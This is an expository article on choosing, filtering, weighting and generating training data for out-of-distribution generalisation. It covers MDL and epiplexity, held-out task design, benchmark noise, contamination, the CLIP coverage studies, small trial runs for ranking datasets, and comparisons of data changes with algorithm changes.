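# Selecting, curating and generating training data for out-of-distribution generalisation

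## What it means to select data instead of a model

In machine learning, a model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, and training adjusts these to fit a collection of examples. Data selection means choosing, reweighting, transforming or generating the examples while keeping the learning method roughly the same. Most machine learning theory instead takes the examples as given and studies how to choose the model that suits them best. The difference between selecting data and selecting a model matters most when people use a model on tasks, or in conditions, that the training data did not contain. This is the usual situation for large language models, which learn to predict text but which people use for translation, programming, advice and much else.

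### Choosing a model for fixed data

A supervised learning problem, as Zhao (2026) sets it out in *From Approximation to Emergence*, begins with a probability distribution over pairs of inputs and outputs, a loss function and a class of candidate models. The loss function measures how far a prediction falls from the true output. If X is an input (an English sentence, say), Y its correct output (the French translation), f a model and ℓ the loss function, then the risk of f is its average loss over the whole distribution:

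R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

Nobody can compute this exactly, because only a sample from the distribution is available. Classical theory therefore assumes that training and test examples are all drawn independently from the same fixed probability distribution (Ben-David, 2012, *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*). Such examples are called independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. If the assumption holds, the model's error on a few examples kept out of training is a fair estimate of its error on all future ones. Test data that satisfy the assumption are called in-distribution.

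Model selection is the choice of architecture, size, settings or learning algorithm for a fixed dataset. Error on the training examples is a poor guide to that choice. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* gives the standard illustration. Some polynomial of degree n − 1 passes exactly through any n points, but it fits the noise in the sample and usually predicts new points badly, while a straight line may be too simple to fit the pattern. *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (Arlot and Celisse, 2009) explains that in many classical settings the expected excess loss is roughly the sum of two terms. One is the gap between the truth and the best function in the model class, which shrinks as the class grows. The other is proportional to the number of dimensions D of the class, and in least-squares regression it equals Dσ²/n,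 where σ² is the variance of the noise and n is the number of examples.

Cross-validation is a way to find the balance by experiment. The researcher splits the data, trains every candidate on one part and measures its loss on the other, often repeating this with different splits and averaging the results, then keeps the candidate with the lowest estimated risk. Arlot and Celisse attribute the method's popularity to how little it assumes, namely that the data are i.i.d. They also point out that, even under this assumption, some versions provably fail at some model selection problems. The assumption is a problem for out-of-distribution work because a validation sample taken from the training corpus can only estimate performance on more data from the same distribution.

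The minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen developed from 1978 onwards, reaches a similar balance without splitting the data. Its starting point is that any regularity in a dataset makes a shorter description of it possible. In the two-part version, the best hypothesis H for data D is the one that minimises

L(H) + L(D|H)

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis and L(D|H) the number needed to describe the data with its help. For a hypothesis that assigns probabilities, L(D|H) = −log₂ P(D|H), so data that the hypothesis makes probable cost few bits.

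One of Grünwald's examples is a sequence of 10,000 binary digits with about four times as many 0s as 1s. Suppose there are exactly 8,000 0s and 2,000 1s, and compare two models, a fair coin and a biased coin whose bias has to be stated. The fair coin has no parameter to state, and encoding each digit takes one bit. The biased coin first needs about 14 bits to state the number of 1s. That number lies between 0 and 10,000, and 14 bits can distinguish 16,384 values. Encoding each 0 then takes log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 0.32 bits, and encoding each 1 takes log₂(1/0.2) ≈ 2.32 bits.

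| Candidate | Bits for the model | Bits for the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Biased coin, 20% ones | 14 | 7,219 | 7,233 |

MDL selects the biased coin by a wide margin. Had the sequence contained 5,010 ones, fitting the bias would have saved about 0.03 bits on the data but added 14 bits to the model's description, so MDL would have selected the fair coin. The choice also depends on which models are considered. A sequence that only repeats "0001" takes over 8,000 bits to encode with the biased coin, but a few hundred with a one-line program that prints "0001" 2,500 times.

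The first term is hard to define for neural networks. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) note in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that encoding a network's parameters requires rounding them to some precision, and that the choice of precision changes the trade-off. They also describe a continuing debate over whether this formal Occam's razor applies at all to networks large enough to memorise their training sets. Whatever the outcome, MDL and cross-validation rank models against one dataset and give no reason to prefer one dataset to another.

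### Leaving the training distribution

Arjovsky (2021), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, uses the case of a translation system trained on United Nations documents. If its users give it new UN documents, the problem is in-distribution. If they give it their own messages, with other words, looser grammar and shorter sentences, the problem is out-of-distribution (OOD), which by definition covers every case where the test data come from a different distribution. His measure of success is the worst case. Let each possible condition of use, or environment, e have its own risk Rᵉ(f). Then

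R^OOD(f) = max Rᵉ(f), over all environments e in which the model might have to work.

An average over environments would be less severe, but it requires a probability for each environment, and people seldom know those.

Without some assumption about how these environments relate to the training data, nobody can guarantee a low value. For any learning method, training set and input outside that set, there could be two worlds that produce the same training set but differ in the right answer for that input. The method receives identical data in both worlds and has no basis for answering differently, so a correct answer in one is a mistake in the other. A larger training set doesn't help if both worlds would have produced that too.

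In Arjovsky's thought experiment, every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier that uses the animal's shape and one that uses the colour of the ground both reach zero training error, and they differ only on pictures such as a cow on a beach. *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) makes a corresponding point about tasks built out of parts. Some solutions that fit the training data may combine the parts correctly while others do not, and training loss alone cannot provably distinguish them. The missing information has to come from elsewhere, such as the architecture, penalties that favour some solutions, or additional data. Data selection is therefore one of several competing ways to introduce an assumption.

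Some natural-sounding assumptions turn out to be too weak. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, studied a learner that has labelled examples from the training distribution and unlabelled ones from the test distribution. They considered three assumptions:

- the inputs in training and in use have similar distributions;
- some single classifier in the candidate class does well on both;
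- the correct label for any given input follows the same rule in both (the "covariate shift" assumption).

Ben David and colleagues proved that the third assumption, the popular one, does not suffice for learning even when combined with one of the other two. They also showed that reweighting the training examples to resemble the unlabelled test inputs, an intuitive remedy for a mismatch, is not always safe. For some pairs of tasks that look the same to the learner, reweighting greatly improves results on one and dramatically worsens them on the other.

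The linking assumption usually takes one of two forms, coverage or shared structure. Coverage means that the training data include the new conditions in the respects that matter. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) proves that, in linear classification, OOD generalisation cannot be guaranteed unless the features whose relationship to the label stays the same take overlapping values in training and in use.

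A dataset can cover test inputs that it doesn't contain. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) defines coverage by substitution. Suppose the answer to a three-symbol input depends on its first two symbols only through some hidden intermediate value. If the training data show AB and CD giving the same answer when followed by the same third symbol, for at least k different third symbols and with no counterexample, a learner has grounds to swap one pair for the other. Having seen ABE, it can then answer CDE. The k-coverage of a dataset is the set of all inputs reachable from a training input by a chain of such swaps. It depends only on the dataset, not on the architecture or learning algorithm, and for fixed-length tasks like this one a program can compute it before anyone trains a model. Inputs outside the k-coverage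 require some mechanism other than substitution.

Shared structure is the more ambitious assumption. The new task may never appear in training, but its solution reuses pieces that do. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) gives a theoretical example using chain-of-thought, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before an answer. The training data contain only single steps, and the target task strings T of them together. The risk on the whole task is then at most the sum of the risks on the single steps, times a factor of the order of k, where k is now the number of output symbols per step. The factor does not grow with T, although the sum may. This guarantee depends on the theory's assumption that the new task is a chain of familiar steps.

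Nobody can state the stipulation as neatly for a general-purpose language model. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Su, Potapczynski and colleagues, 2026) offers it as a hypothesis: data with more structure may contain shared circuits and subprograms (pieces of learned computation) that a wider range of later tasks can reuse.

### What a training run spends

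Language models read text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it assigned probability p to the token that actually comes next, its loss on that token is log₂(1/p) bits, so the loss is 2 bits when p is 1/4. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.) The reported loss is the average over tokens, so multiplying a finished model's loss on a text by the number of tokens in the text gives L(D|H) in the two-part code for that text.

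Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, and usually consists of next-token prediction over a broad corpus. Fine-tuning then trains the pretrained model further on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as instructions paired with good responses. These stages have different purposes, so what counts as good data also differs. A team that fine-tunes for medical questions, unlike one that pretrains a general-purpose model, knows roughly what its target looks like.

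The compute budget is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOPs, allowed for training. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses the common approximation that training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes 6ND operations. Training a model with 1.3 billion parameters on 125 billion tokens therefore requires about 10²¹ operations. Fixing the budget and the model size also fixes the number of tokens, so adding tokens from one source means removing as many from another. Far more data is available than such a run can use. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, held about 250 billion pages in late 2023, according to *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024).

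### Choosing data for a fixed budget

Finzi and colleagues observe that much of learning theory treats the training distribution as fixed and focuses on choosing the model. They add that modern systems have to handle tasks nobody specified at training time, and that their success often depends more on their training data than on their architecture. They therefore ask, "instead of model selection, how do we perform data selection?", meaning which data a model should train on when compute is fixed.

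Albalak and colleagues define data selection as a function that takes a raw dataset and an objective and returns a dataset intended to make a model trained on it score as well as possible on that objective. In their probabilistic view, the optimal dataset is the one that most closely matches the evaluation distribution. This is sensible when that distribution is known, but if the future tasks are unknown, selection has to rely on some other property of the data.

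If we reverse MDL by fixing the learner and choosing the dataset with the shortest total description, we select a file of zeros. Selecting for low training loss fails for the same reason, since a corpus can be easy to predict simply because it contains little. Finzi and colleagues instead measure how much structure a learner with limited compute can extract from a dataset, which they call epiplexity. They find the program that gives the shortest two-part description of the dataset within a fixed compute limit, and epiplexity is the length of that program alone, excluding the bits for the data.

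This is why the paper remarks that epiplexity can be viewed as the dual of MDL. MDL is a criterion for choosing a model when the dataset is fixed, while epiplexity is a criterion for choosing a dataset when the computation budget is fixed. MDL penalises model length, whereas selecting data by epiplexity means looking for datasets whose best model is long. For example, MDL finds a good model for 10,000 tosses of a fair coin (the fair-coin model) and for 2,500 repetitions of 0001 (a one-line program). Someone choosing training data would want neither dataset, because in both cases the best model is tiny and a learner would gain almost nothing.

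"Dual" is used loosely here. In optimisation, a dual problem normally comes with a theorem relating its solution to that of the original, and the remark includes no such theorem. The linking assumption is also still needed. Choosing data by the amount of structure is a bet that the new task will share some of it, but a long learned program might consist of structure that the task never uses. Finzi and colleagues say that their measure does not guarantee generalisation to any specific task.

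### Four kinds of intervention

Whatever the criterion, practitioners can change a dataset in four ways: filtering examples, weighting them, transforming or generating them, and ordering them. They often combine several.

Filtering keeps some examples and removes the rest. For instance, Albalak and colleagues describe a rule that scores each document by how likely it is to be a Wikipedia article and keeps only those that score above 0.9.

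Weighting changes how often the model trains on each kind of example. Suppose a corpus holds 80 billion tokens of web text and 20 billion of books, and the trainer uses every book twice. If training is still limited to 100 billion tokens, the second pass replaces 20 billion tokens of web text, and books' share of the training data rises from a fifth to two fifths.

Transforming data means rewriting existing examples. A developer might strip the HTML tags out of web pages, for instance, so that markup does not take up part of the training of a model meant for ordinary prose. Generating data means producing new examples, as when Su and colleagues train one model to write training text for another.

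Ordering changes the sequence of the data but not its content. It can apply across examples, as in a curriculum that starts with easy material, or within a single example. Finzi and colleagues use chess games for the second case. If a record lists the moves and then the final position, the position follows mechanically from the rules. If the final position comes first, a model that predicts the record from left to right has to work out which moves could have led there.

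## Testing whether a model handles tasks it was not trained for

After filtering, weighting, rewriting or reordering a dataset, a team has to test whether a model trained on the result does better than one trained on the original. These tests become part of the selection method. A team that tries fifty filters and keeps the one with the best score on a science quiz has fitted its data to the quiz, even if no quiz question entered the training set. The team should therefore settle its tests before it chooses any data.

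### Held-out tasks

To test whether a model handles new tasks, a team needs to name a specific task and a condition that anyone can check is missing from the training data, such as classifying chest X-rays from a hospital that contributed no training images. The team can then divide a list of such tasks and conditions into development tasks, which may guide the choice of data, and held-out tasks, whose scores nobody looks at until the choice is final. Holding out a few questions from every benchmark is not enough because, like cross-validation, it only tests the model on examples similar to those already used.

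Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, give some idea of how much results can drop on tasks that were not used for selection. They looked for a statistic that takes little compute and ranks 18 language models in the same order as six hard reasoning benchmarks do. They calculated 80 candidate statistics from the probabilities that a model assigns to the tokens of a worked solution. When they picked the best single statistic using all six benchmarks, its rank correlation with the benchmark scores averaged 0.62 (1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship). When they picked it on four benchmarks and scored it on the other two, the average over all 15 possible splits was 0.54. For a combination of three statistics, the average fell from 0.88 to 0.78. Some of the drop occurred because the second procedure also hid 40%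 of the models from the selection step. But some drop is to be expected whenever people choose among many candidates by score, whether statistics or datasets, because part of the winner's lead is luck on those particular tasks.

Even this split makes the test a little too easy. Two of the six benchmarks, AIME and HMMT, are mathematics competitions, so making choices based on one and testing on the other does not require much generalisation. It is safer to keep related tasks on the same side of the split. If the team sees a disappointing score on a held-out task and adjusts its filter in response, that task has become a development task and the team needs a new held-out task.

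### How many questions and how many runs

Suppose a held-out test has 1,000 questions and the model answers half of them correctly. Each question scores 1 or 0, with variance p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a correct answer. If the questions are an independent sample from the task, the standard error of the accuracy is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.5 × 0.5/1,000) ≈ 0.016

or 1.6 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so a score of 50% means roughly 47% to 53%. If two models answer separate sets of 1,000 questions, the standard error of the difference is √2 times larger, about 2.2 points, and a gap of 3 points could easily be chance. Giving both models the same questions helps, because then only the questions on which they disagree add noise. If they disagree on 10% of them, about equally in each direction, the standard error of the difference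 is √(0.1/1,000), or 1 point. Halving any of these figures takes four times as many questions.

This arithmetic only covers chance variation in the questions. Training is random too, because the model's initial parameters and the order of its data depend on a random seed. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found that the standard deviation between otherwise identical runs of a one-billion-parameter model could reach 2 points of accuracy for some datasets on most tasks. With that much noise and k runs on each of two datasets, the standard error of the difference between their averages is 2 × √(2/k) points, which is 2.8 points with one run each and 1.6 with three. To detect a true difference of 2 points at two standard errors, a team would need eight runs per dataset, which few teams can afford with full-size models.

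Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, found a way to estimate the noise with less compute. They trained 20 one-billion-parameter models, varying only the initial parameters in ten and only the data order in the other ten. They then compared the spread of scores in each group with the variation between checkpoints (saved copies of the model) near the end of a single run. The two were closely correlated, with R² of 0.82 for initial parameters and 0.86 for data order. One run is therefore enough to show roughly which benchmarks are noisy, and averaging scores over the last few checkpoints removes some of the noise without further training.

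### Copies of the test, and the coverage objection

A good held-out score means little if the training data contain test questions or near copies of them, a problem called contamination. For text, a common check searches the training data for long runs of words that also appear in the test, but this misses paraphrases and translations. For images, researchers can compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes so that similar images get similar lists.

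Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, used embeddings to compare ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of drawings, with LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned web images. 3.1% of the drawings had near duplicates in LAION-400M, but only 0.04% had near duplicates in the training set of ImageNet, an older collection of about 1.3 million labelled images, mostly photographs. It makes sense to remove near duplicates of test images from the whole pool before selecting training data. Otherwise a method that looks for data resembling the target task may select a disproportionate share of them, and part of its apparent advantage will come from training on near copies of the test images.

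The main objection to OOD tests is that web-scale datasets contain some examples of nearly everything. Even if the training data include no copies of the test items, a test that was OOD for an older, narrower dataset may be in-distribution for a model trained on the web. A high score then reflects the coverage of the training data and is poor evidence of how the model would handle conditions the data lack.

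CLIP, an image-text model from OpenAI, learns to match images with captions, and can then classify a new picture by finding the caption that fits best. It does far better on drawings than models trained on ImageNet. Either it has learned something more general from its larger and more varied data, or its training data included many drawings.

In 2023, Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested a narrow version of the second explanation. They added ImageNet to a deduplicated version of the web collection, making about 201 million images in all. For each drawing in the ImageNet-Sketch test set, they found the most similar ImageNet image and deleted every web image that was more similar to the drawing. This removed 8.3 million images, so that no drawing had a closer match in the training set than in ImageNet. When they trained CLIP from scratch on the remaining images, its accuracy on the drawings fell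 from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ImageNet-trained model with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs would score about 14%. They concluded that close matches help but cannot explain most of CLIP's performance.

They acknowledged that the pruning was limited because it only removed drawings that resembled particular test drawings. For a test sketch of a dog, it removed the most similar dog sketches but left sketches of other animals. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) therefore tried to remove the whole style. They labelled 19,000 random web images by hand as natural images, renditions (drawings, paintings, graphics and so on) or ambiguous, and trained classifiers on most of these labels. They set the threshold so that 98% of the images classified as natural in a validation sample were natural, which gave them 57 million natural images.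 They also cleaned the test sets. In several of these, at least 5% of the images were from the wrong category. CLIP's average accuracy on the cleaned tests was as follows.

| 57 million training images | Natural test images | Rendition test images |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of the web collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |

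A model trained without renditions was less than half as accurate on renditions as a model trained on a random sample, even though renditions made up only an estimated 8–14% of that sample. The ratio between the two accuracies stayed about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, so there was no sign that more photographs would close the gap.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues also ran their classifiers on the pruned training set from 2023. Most of the renditions remained after pruning, making up at least 6.4% of the set, compared with at least 7.9% before. The two results are therefore compatible, since CLIP can do without near copies of the test images but needs examples of their style. It might combine what it learned from photographs of dogs and sketches of cats, for instance, to recognise a sketch of a dog, but neither study tested this directly.

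The coverage objection is therefore largely right for CLIP and drawings. CLIP learns something about drawings from photographs alone, but much less than people had assumed. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the same for other kinds of shift, which is plausible, though they studied only this one.

If users are going to submit drawings, adding drawings to the training set is an excellent idea. But good results on drawings then don't show that the model will cope with conditions nobody thought to include. Supporting that claim takes an experiment like the one from 2024, in which researchers remove a condition from the training data and retrain. This is harder for text, which rarely divides so neatly into styles, but possible. The DataDecide corpora include versions of one collection without its code or without its Reddit posts, although stray code on ordinary web pages would presumably remain.

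### What an average can hide

Even a proper OOD test can mislead if its result is a single number. On many benchmarks, models with higher in-distribution accuracy also have higher OOD accuracy. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that this pattern is often a product of averaging. People have often interpreted it instead as a sign that shortcuts (features that predict the answer in training but not in the new conditions) are rare in practice.

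OODSelect starts with hundreds or thousands of varied models trained on the same data, and a record of which OOD test examples each model gets right. It then searches for a subset of the OOD test set, of a given size, on which the models' accuracy is as negatively correlated as possible with their in-distribution accuracy. It gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent, with a penalty for deviating from the chosen size. The correlations below come from models that were not used in the search.

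In one case, models trained on four collections of chest X-rays were tested on a fifth from another hospital system. The correlation between the models' in-distribution and OOD accuracy was 0.86 over all 71,433 test images, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. Since overall accuracy is a weighted average of accuracy on the two parts, the positive correlation must come from the other 16,433 images, less than a quarter of the test set.

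| Benchmark | What is new in the test | OOD examples | Largest subset with a correlation of about −0.3 or below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | Demographic groups mentioned | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) |
| Camelyon (tumour slides) | Hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) |
| VLCS (objects) | Photo collection | 2,656 | 800 (30%) |
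| Camelyon (tumour slides) | Hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife) | Camera location | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) |
| PACS (objects) | Sketches | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |

Salaudeen and colleagues have reasonable answers to the worry that a search over this many examples will always find a subset with the desired property. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. The examples that models most often got wrong gave a correlation near zero, so difficulty or bad labels alone do not explain the effect. The reversal also survived, though more weakly, when the models used for the search and the check came from different architecture families. Still, the search picks the least favourable examples by design, so the sizes in the table do not estimate how often shortcuts do harm. It is also hard to say what the selected images have in common. In the X-ray subset, 68% had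 the label "Pleural Other", against 61% in the full test set, a real difference but surely too small to account for the whole reversal.

Salaudeen and colleagues also tested vision-language models, a class that includes CLIP, without training them on the benchmarks. On the selected subsets, the correlations were all positive, from 0.62 to 1.00. The researchers decline to call this robustness, partly because of the coverage problem: the benchmarks are public and may well have been in the models' training data.

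All of these experiments varied the model and kept the training data fixed, but a team comparing datasets could make the same mistake. A new filter might raise average accuracy at an unfamiliar hospital while lowering it for most of the patients there. The team could catch some of these cases by reporting results for each named condition and checking the worst result as well as the average, but it would still miss drops in accuracy on subsets that nobody has named.

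### When small trial runs rank datasets correctly

Training a full-size model on every candidate dataset is too expensive, so teams usually compare candidates with small trial runs and assume that the ranking will hold at full size. Magnusson and colleagues built DataDecide to measure how often it does. They took 25 text corpora that differed in their sources, filtering and deduplication, and trained models of 14 sizes on each, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. They used three seeds for each combination and scored the resulting 1,050 models on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. For each of the 300 pairs of corpora, they defined the correct winner as the one with the higher average score over three runs at the largest size.

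Results from models with 150 million parameters predicted the correct winner in about 80% of 300 comparisons, using roughly 2% of the compute of the largest models. That is much better than chance, but still leaves about 60 wrong predictions. Some of these were probably near-ties, where the wrong choice matters little. Fitting a trend across several small model sizes and extrapolating it did no better for the same compute in any of the eight versions tested.

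The hit rate depended heavily on the benchmark. ARC Easy, a set of science questions, gave useful rankings with tiny models, while BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, gave almost none until the full-size runs were well under way. Small models often score near chance on hard tasks, which leaves no meaningful differences to rank. Recording the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, instead of whether it picks that answer, can help. On two programming benchmarks this raised the hit rate from roughly chance to 80%, although it didn't help on two mathematics benchmarks. Patel and colleagues ranked the same corpora using statistics from worked solutions, which did as well as direct evaluation with about 10,000 times less compute. The method needs solutions to the tasks in question, so it is suited to development tasks.

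Heineman and colleagues offer a general explanation for these differences, based on the ratio of a benchmark's signal to its noise. Signal is the largest gap between any two models' scores, and noise is the standard deviation of scores over the last few checkpoints, both divided by the average score. The ratio has a correlation of 0.79 with the hit rate, which neither quantity predicts well alone. Trial runs therefore tend to rank datasets correctly when the differences in score between datasets are much larger than the noise.

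DataDecide uses the same benchmarks at both model sizes, so its 80% figure covers only how well results from small models predict results from larger ones. A team that ranks datasets on development tasks in the hope of doing well on held-out tasks also needs the ranking to hold across tasks, which the 80% figure does not measure.

More noise is not the only way a ranking can fail, and more seeds will not fix a bias. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, showed that the result can depend on the learning rate, η, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. They compared a well-known web corpus with a version from which they had removed more repetitive text. The original won at one ordinary learning rate and lost at a slightly higher one. Their explanation considers a single step. If v is the gradient of the loss on validation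 text, g the gradient on the training data and H the curvature of the validation loss, then the step changes the validation loss by approximately

−η v·g + (η²/2) gᵀHg

At ordinary learning rates, the second term can be large enough to reverse a ranking of datasets. At very small learning rates, only the first term matters, and it measures how well the training data push the model in the direction that helps on the validation text. Across 23 datasets, the rank correlation between small models and larger, individually tuned ones was below 0.75 when the small models used standard learning rates and above 0.92 when they used much smaller rates.

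This fix takes little compute, but its drawback for OOD work is that the first term rewards training data that resemble the validation text. The main measure was loss on the Pile, a large mixed corpus, and 10 of the 23 datasets were made from the Pile. Wang and colleagues also found better agreement on most of their question-answering benchmarks, so the method does more than reward similarity to the validation text. Even so, a ranking can be stable across sizes and still mostly measure similarity to validation text that doesn't represent the OOD tasks.

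Small trial runs can also mislead when the full run repeats a scarce source many times. Suppose the full run will use 8 billion tokens, half of them from a good source that holds only 100 million. The model will go through that source 40 times. A trial run of 500 million tokens with the same proportions goes through it only 2.5 times, so the source looks better than it will after 40 passes. In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) shrank the scarce source by the same factor as the run, which keeps the number of passes the same. They mixed Wikipedia articles with web text for a model of 1.17 billion parameters, and used trial runs with a sixteenth of the tokens. The ordinary trial's estimate of the best share of web text was off by 85 percentage points, and the corrected trial's by 10. For their smallest model, with 30 million parameters, the correction increased the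 error from 25 points to 55.

Zhou and colleagues kept the model size fixed and shortened only the training run. If the trial also uses a smaller model, matching the number of passes may not be enough, because the best number changes with model size. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, Wang and Kanamori (2026) found that 16 passes over a scientific and mathematical corpus gave a lower loss than 8 for a model with 50 million parameters, but 8 gave a lower loss than 16 at 80 million. At 520 million, 8 passes gave the lower loss in all twelve paired comparisons, by about 0.5 nats, with half as many training tokens. Both studies measured loss on held-out text from the scarce source, so on an unfamiliar task the best number of passes might change at a different model size or not at all.

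The ranking of data filters can also change. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared an unfiltered sample of web pages with five filtered versions of it. As compute increased, the unfiltered sample went from the worst of the six to the best.

The errors from repetition, model size and filtering all make a small, clean or heavily repeated dataset look better in a small trial than it will be in a larger run. A team can discount such results a little, but it is safer to carry several candidates forward. Wang and Kanamori did this with two other corpora, one medical and one legal. They used the loss curves of three small models to choose three of seven repetition counts to test at 520 million parameters. Both shortlists included the best count, whereas reusing the best count from the largest of the small models would have raised the loss by 0.85 nats on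 the medical corpus and 2.49 on the legal one. They estimated that the small runs and the shortlisted large ones together would take about a third of the compute needed to test all seven counts at the larger size.

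## Deciding whether to change the data or the model

Once a team has settled its tests, it has to decide whether to look for better training data or change the model, which here includes the architecture, the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates) and the rest of the training method. The fairest way to compare the two is to vary one and hold the other fixed. In most such experiments, changing the data has helped more, though the experiments covered fairly narrow ranges of models. In a few small experiments, changing only the optimiser determined whether a model could handle a new case.

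### New algorithms for the same images

During the 2010s, researchers published dozens of algorithms for domain generalisation. In this problem, a model trains on images from several labelled domains, such as photographs, cartoons and paintings, and then has to classify images from a new one, such as sketches. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), ignores the domain labels and minimises the average loss. The specialised algorithms use the domain labels to try to learn patterns that hold in every domain. CORAL, for example, trains a model to produce features whose means and covariances match across domains. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features for which the same linear classifier works best in every domain.

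Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, pointed out that published comparisons used different architectures, datasets and tuning. They tested ERM and eight specialised algorithms on seven image datasets. On each dataset, every algorithm used the same network and image augmentation, and tried 20 random hyperparameter settings for each test domain. They ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all. The table shows average accuracy.

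| Data used to choose the settings | ERM | IRM | CORAL | Best specialised algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back examples from the training domains | 67.0% | 66.0% | 67.2% | 67.2% |
| Each training domain held out in turn | 63.8% | 62.9% | 63.9% | 64.7% |
| Examples from the test domain | 68.9% | 69.2% | 69.1% | 69.4% |

No algorithm beat ERM's average by more than one point. The one large gain on a single dataset was on Coloured MNIST, which consists of handwritten digits whose colour relates to the label differently in each domain. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings using examples from the test domain, IRM scored 70.2% and ERM 58.5%. When they used only the training domains, IRM scored 51.8% and ERM 52.0%. IRM therefore helped here only when its settings were chosen using data from the new domain, and a team that has such data could train on it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz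 similarly say that, in practice, the easiest way to classify cartoons would be to collect a small labelled set of them.

Their version of ERM beat the best published averages on four of the datasets, and they attributed this partly to a larger network and careful tuning. Some modelling work may therefore still help, even though the specialised methods did not.

Newer algorithms have done better, mostly by starting from CLIP. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito et al., 2024) compared a dozen methods on five of the same datasets. Ordinary fine-tuning (ERM) averaged 65.5%, and the best single algorithm, CLIPood, averaged 78.1%. CLIP without fine-tuning scored 71.5%, so ordinary fine-tuning had made it worse on new domains. CLIPood keeps the model close to its starting point by averaging the fine-tuned parameters with the original ones. About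 half of its advantage over ERM therefore comes from avoiding the loss that ordinary fine-tuning causes.

Teterwak and colleagues also split the test images by how closely CLIP had matched each one to its correct label before fine-tuning. CLIPood scored 84.7% on the well-matched images and 57.1% on the poorly matched ones, where ERM scored 47.0%. They concluded that current algorithms mainly rely on what the model learned in pretraining. This is probably right, but the poorly matched images are also harder. Even a model trained on the target domain scored only 75.8% on them, against 91.0% on the well-matched ones. About two thirds of the gap between CLIPood and that model on the poorly matched images comes from one dataset of wildlife photographs, on which CLIPood scored 19.9% and the other model 83.2%.

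### Ruling out explanations for CLIP

CLIP was far more robust than earlier image models, and it differed from them in both its data and its method. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, considered five possible causes one at a time:

- the size of the training set;
- the distribution of its images;
- the use of captions in training;
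- the use of text prompts at test time;
- the contrastive loss, which rewards a model for matching each image with its own caption and not with the captions of other images.

A model that does better on ordinary photographs usually also does better on unusual ones, so Fang and colleagues needed a measure that separates robustness from general accuracy. Let acc₁ be a model's accuracy on ImageNet and acc₂ its accuracy on a test set from a different distribution. Let β be a curve, fitted to ImageNet-trained models, that predicts acc₂ from acc₁. The effective robustness of a model f is then

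ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

For example, ImageNet-trained models typically lose about 12 points on ImageNetV2, a later attempt to reproduce the ImageNet test set. A model that scores 75% on ImageNet should score about 63% on ImageNetV2. CLIP models lose only about 6 points, so a CLIP model that scores 75% on ImageNet would score about 69% on ImageNetV2, giving it an effective robustness of about 6 points.

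Earlier experiments had ruled out dataset size as the explanation. Training on a random subset of the same images changed accuracy but not effective robustness.

To test whether captions improve robustness, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet images. They used CLIP's method to train one model on the images and this text, and trained an ordinary classifier on the same images with class labels. The two models had about the same effective robustness, far below that of OpenAI's CLIP.

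They then ran the opposite experiment, keeping a more varied collection of about 15 million Flickr images and removing nearly all the language. They first trained a model on the images alone, then trained it to classify 1.7 million of them, which they had labelled by searching the captions for class names. This model scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the OOD tests. A CLIP model trained on all the images and captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%, so the first model achieved almost all of CLIP's robustness without a language model.

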